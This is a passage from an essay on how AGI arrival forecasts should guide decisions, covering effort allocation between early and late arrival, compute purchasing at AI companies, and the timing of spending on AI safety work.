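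Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once she accounts for AI timelines. On the lognormal curve fitted to his dates, an option that takes five years has to be about 1.3 times as valuable as one with immediate results to be the better choice, and an option that takes ten years about 1.8 times. Those are modest requirements if, as he says, people's best options are often several times better than their second best. But he also thinks work on AI risk is more valuable now, while few people do it, which is a reason not to wait.

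### Does early arrival deserve more effort than its probability suggests?

Ord wants governments and academics to prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may emphasize it too much. In a comment on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of it but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival.

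His main reason is leverage, meaning how much a given effort would improve the outcome if AGI arrived at a particular time. He thinks leverage is higher for early arrival because fewer people are working on it, less will have changed by then, and the risks are greater. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AGI comes early. Another commenter doubted that work aimed at early arrival does little harm if AGI comes late, since AI companies have used the prospect of early AGI to justify pushing the technology forward.

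Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, while Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. Some of this gap probably comes from their using different milestones, since AI could automate AI research before it transforms the rest of the world.

A simple model separates the effect of dates from that of leverage. Suppose a community divides its effort between preparing for AGI within five years and preparing for later arrival, and every doubling of the effort on either one improves its chance of success by a fixed amount. If p is the probability of early arrival and leverage is k times as high for early arrival, the best share of effort for early arrival is

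k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

| Probability of arrival within five years | Best share if leverage is equal | Best share if early arrival has four times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 20% | 50% |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 50% | 80% |

If early and late arrival had equal leverage, even Greenblatt's dates would justify only an even split, so his advice that most people should focus on early arrival depends on early arrival having more leverage. He says that accounting for other people's forecasts would widen his distribution a bit and make his median later, but wouldn't make much difference. Ord could keep his own dates and still accept Greenblatt's advice if he thought early arrival had more than four times the leverage of late arrival.

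Estimates of leverage vary widely. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. It uses median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who considered early arrival only 0.22 times as likely as later arrival but thought current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival. They also expected ten times as much total work to be done before a later arrival. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to that total, work aimed at early arrival is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, times as much as work aimed at later arrival.

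His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher from then on. The value of new work then depends on how much each problem has already received, because a given effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore worth only 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work aimed at later arrival.

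Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The relative value of work on early arrival differs fivefold between them, and the dates matter more in the growth model. If AI is certain to arrive within 70 years, the researchers' estimates imply an 18% chance that it arrives in the first 20. In the first model, work on early arrival is the better choice as long as that chance is above about 6%, so a modest change in dates wouldn't alter which work to do. In the growth model the chance has to be above 25%, so a modest shift toward earlier dates could alter it.

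The best plan also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares full automation of AI research by 2027 with full automation by 2035. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover would be about 30% more valuable in the 2035 scenario, and MacAskill estimates about 50%. The main reason is that a tiny group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives suddenly.

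Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once could lower the risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario. They are less convinced that funders could, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. They also admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

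### When one year is decisive

A shift of a few years matters a great deal to a company that has to pay in advance. Fortune (2026) reported in February on an interview in which Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals. He was more confident that very powerful AI would come soon than he was about when the revenue would follow.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. In his illustration, revenue starts at $10 billion a year and grows tenfold annually, reaching $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that bought $1 trillion of computing power a year in expectation of that revenue would go bankrupt if it earned only $800 billion. It could also go bankrupt if the AI it was counting on arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

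Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". This may be true for a government building up its technical expertise, but it is false for a company with an enormous bill due in 2028.

Even with a sharp deadline, a shift in the median matters only if a good deal of probability lies near that deadline. Suppose an order pays off only if AGI arrives within two years, and the company wants at least an even chance of that. With a log-spread of 1.2, moving the median from 1.5 to 2.5 years away lowers the chance from 59% to 43% and reverses the decision. Moving it from 20 to 21 years lowers the chance from 2.8% to 2.5%, and the company wouldn't place the order in either case.

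A more accurate median wouldn't solve Amodei's problem either. He said he wouldn't be surprised if his own estimate of 2026 or 2027 was off by a year or two. If a one-year error would ruin a company, and the company expects errors of that size, its plan has to allow for them. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough computing capacity to benefit from strong growth, but not enough to serve all its customers if revenue kept growing tenfold a year.

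### Budgets can change gradually

A fund that decides each year how much to spend can adjust as forecasts change. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who wants AGI to go well. Saved money earns a return, while money spent now builds up safety research and influence over AI developers. The model computes the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, given a lognormal forecast of AGI's arrival.

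The table gives the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

For medium difficulty, moving the median from 2040 to 2050 lowers the best rate by only two percentage points. If the rate falls evenly over that decade, a three-year shift lowers it by 0.6 points. A three-year shift between 2030 and 2040 lowers it by more than five points.

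Other assumptions can matter more than the median. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model, also with a lognormal arrival date, in which the best spending rate is about 5% a year if the median is a decade away and at most 3% if it is around 2050. One likely reason these rates are so much lower than in Cook and Corlouer's model is that money left over after AGI arrives has value in the simpler model but none in theirs. In an earlier version of the simpler model, leftover money also had no value, and the best spending rate was much higher.

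A funder can also look for a spending rate that works reasonably well whenever AGI arrives. Cook tested fixed rates across many combinations of inputs and found that 4–6% a year did best. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary.

Cook and Corlouer's model is also rough. It has around 40 adjustable inputs, some of which Cook estimated after a few minutes' thought. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is how poorly it models research funded by others, especially when AGI is far away. The model assumes that the funder can't affect when AGI arrives.

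*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how a developer should divide its computing power during an 18-month period of rapid progress, a case where such choices do affect the date. Giving more to safety research means taking it from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. In an example where research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, halving the share for capability research would slow that research to 71% of its normal pace. If the developer did this from the start, the 18-month period would last about 22 months.

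When a decision is gradual, using a slightly outdated forecast also does little harm. In the model of divided effort with equal leverage, the best share of effort to devote to early arrival equals the probability of early arrival. With a log-spread of 1.2, keeping the old split after the median moves from 20 to 23 years loses as much as wasting about 0.2% of the total effort. After a move from 5 to 8 years, the equivalent loss is nearly 5%.
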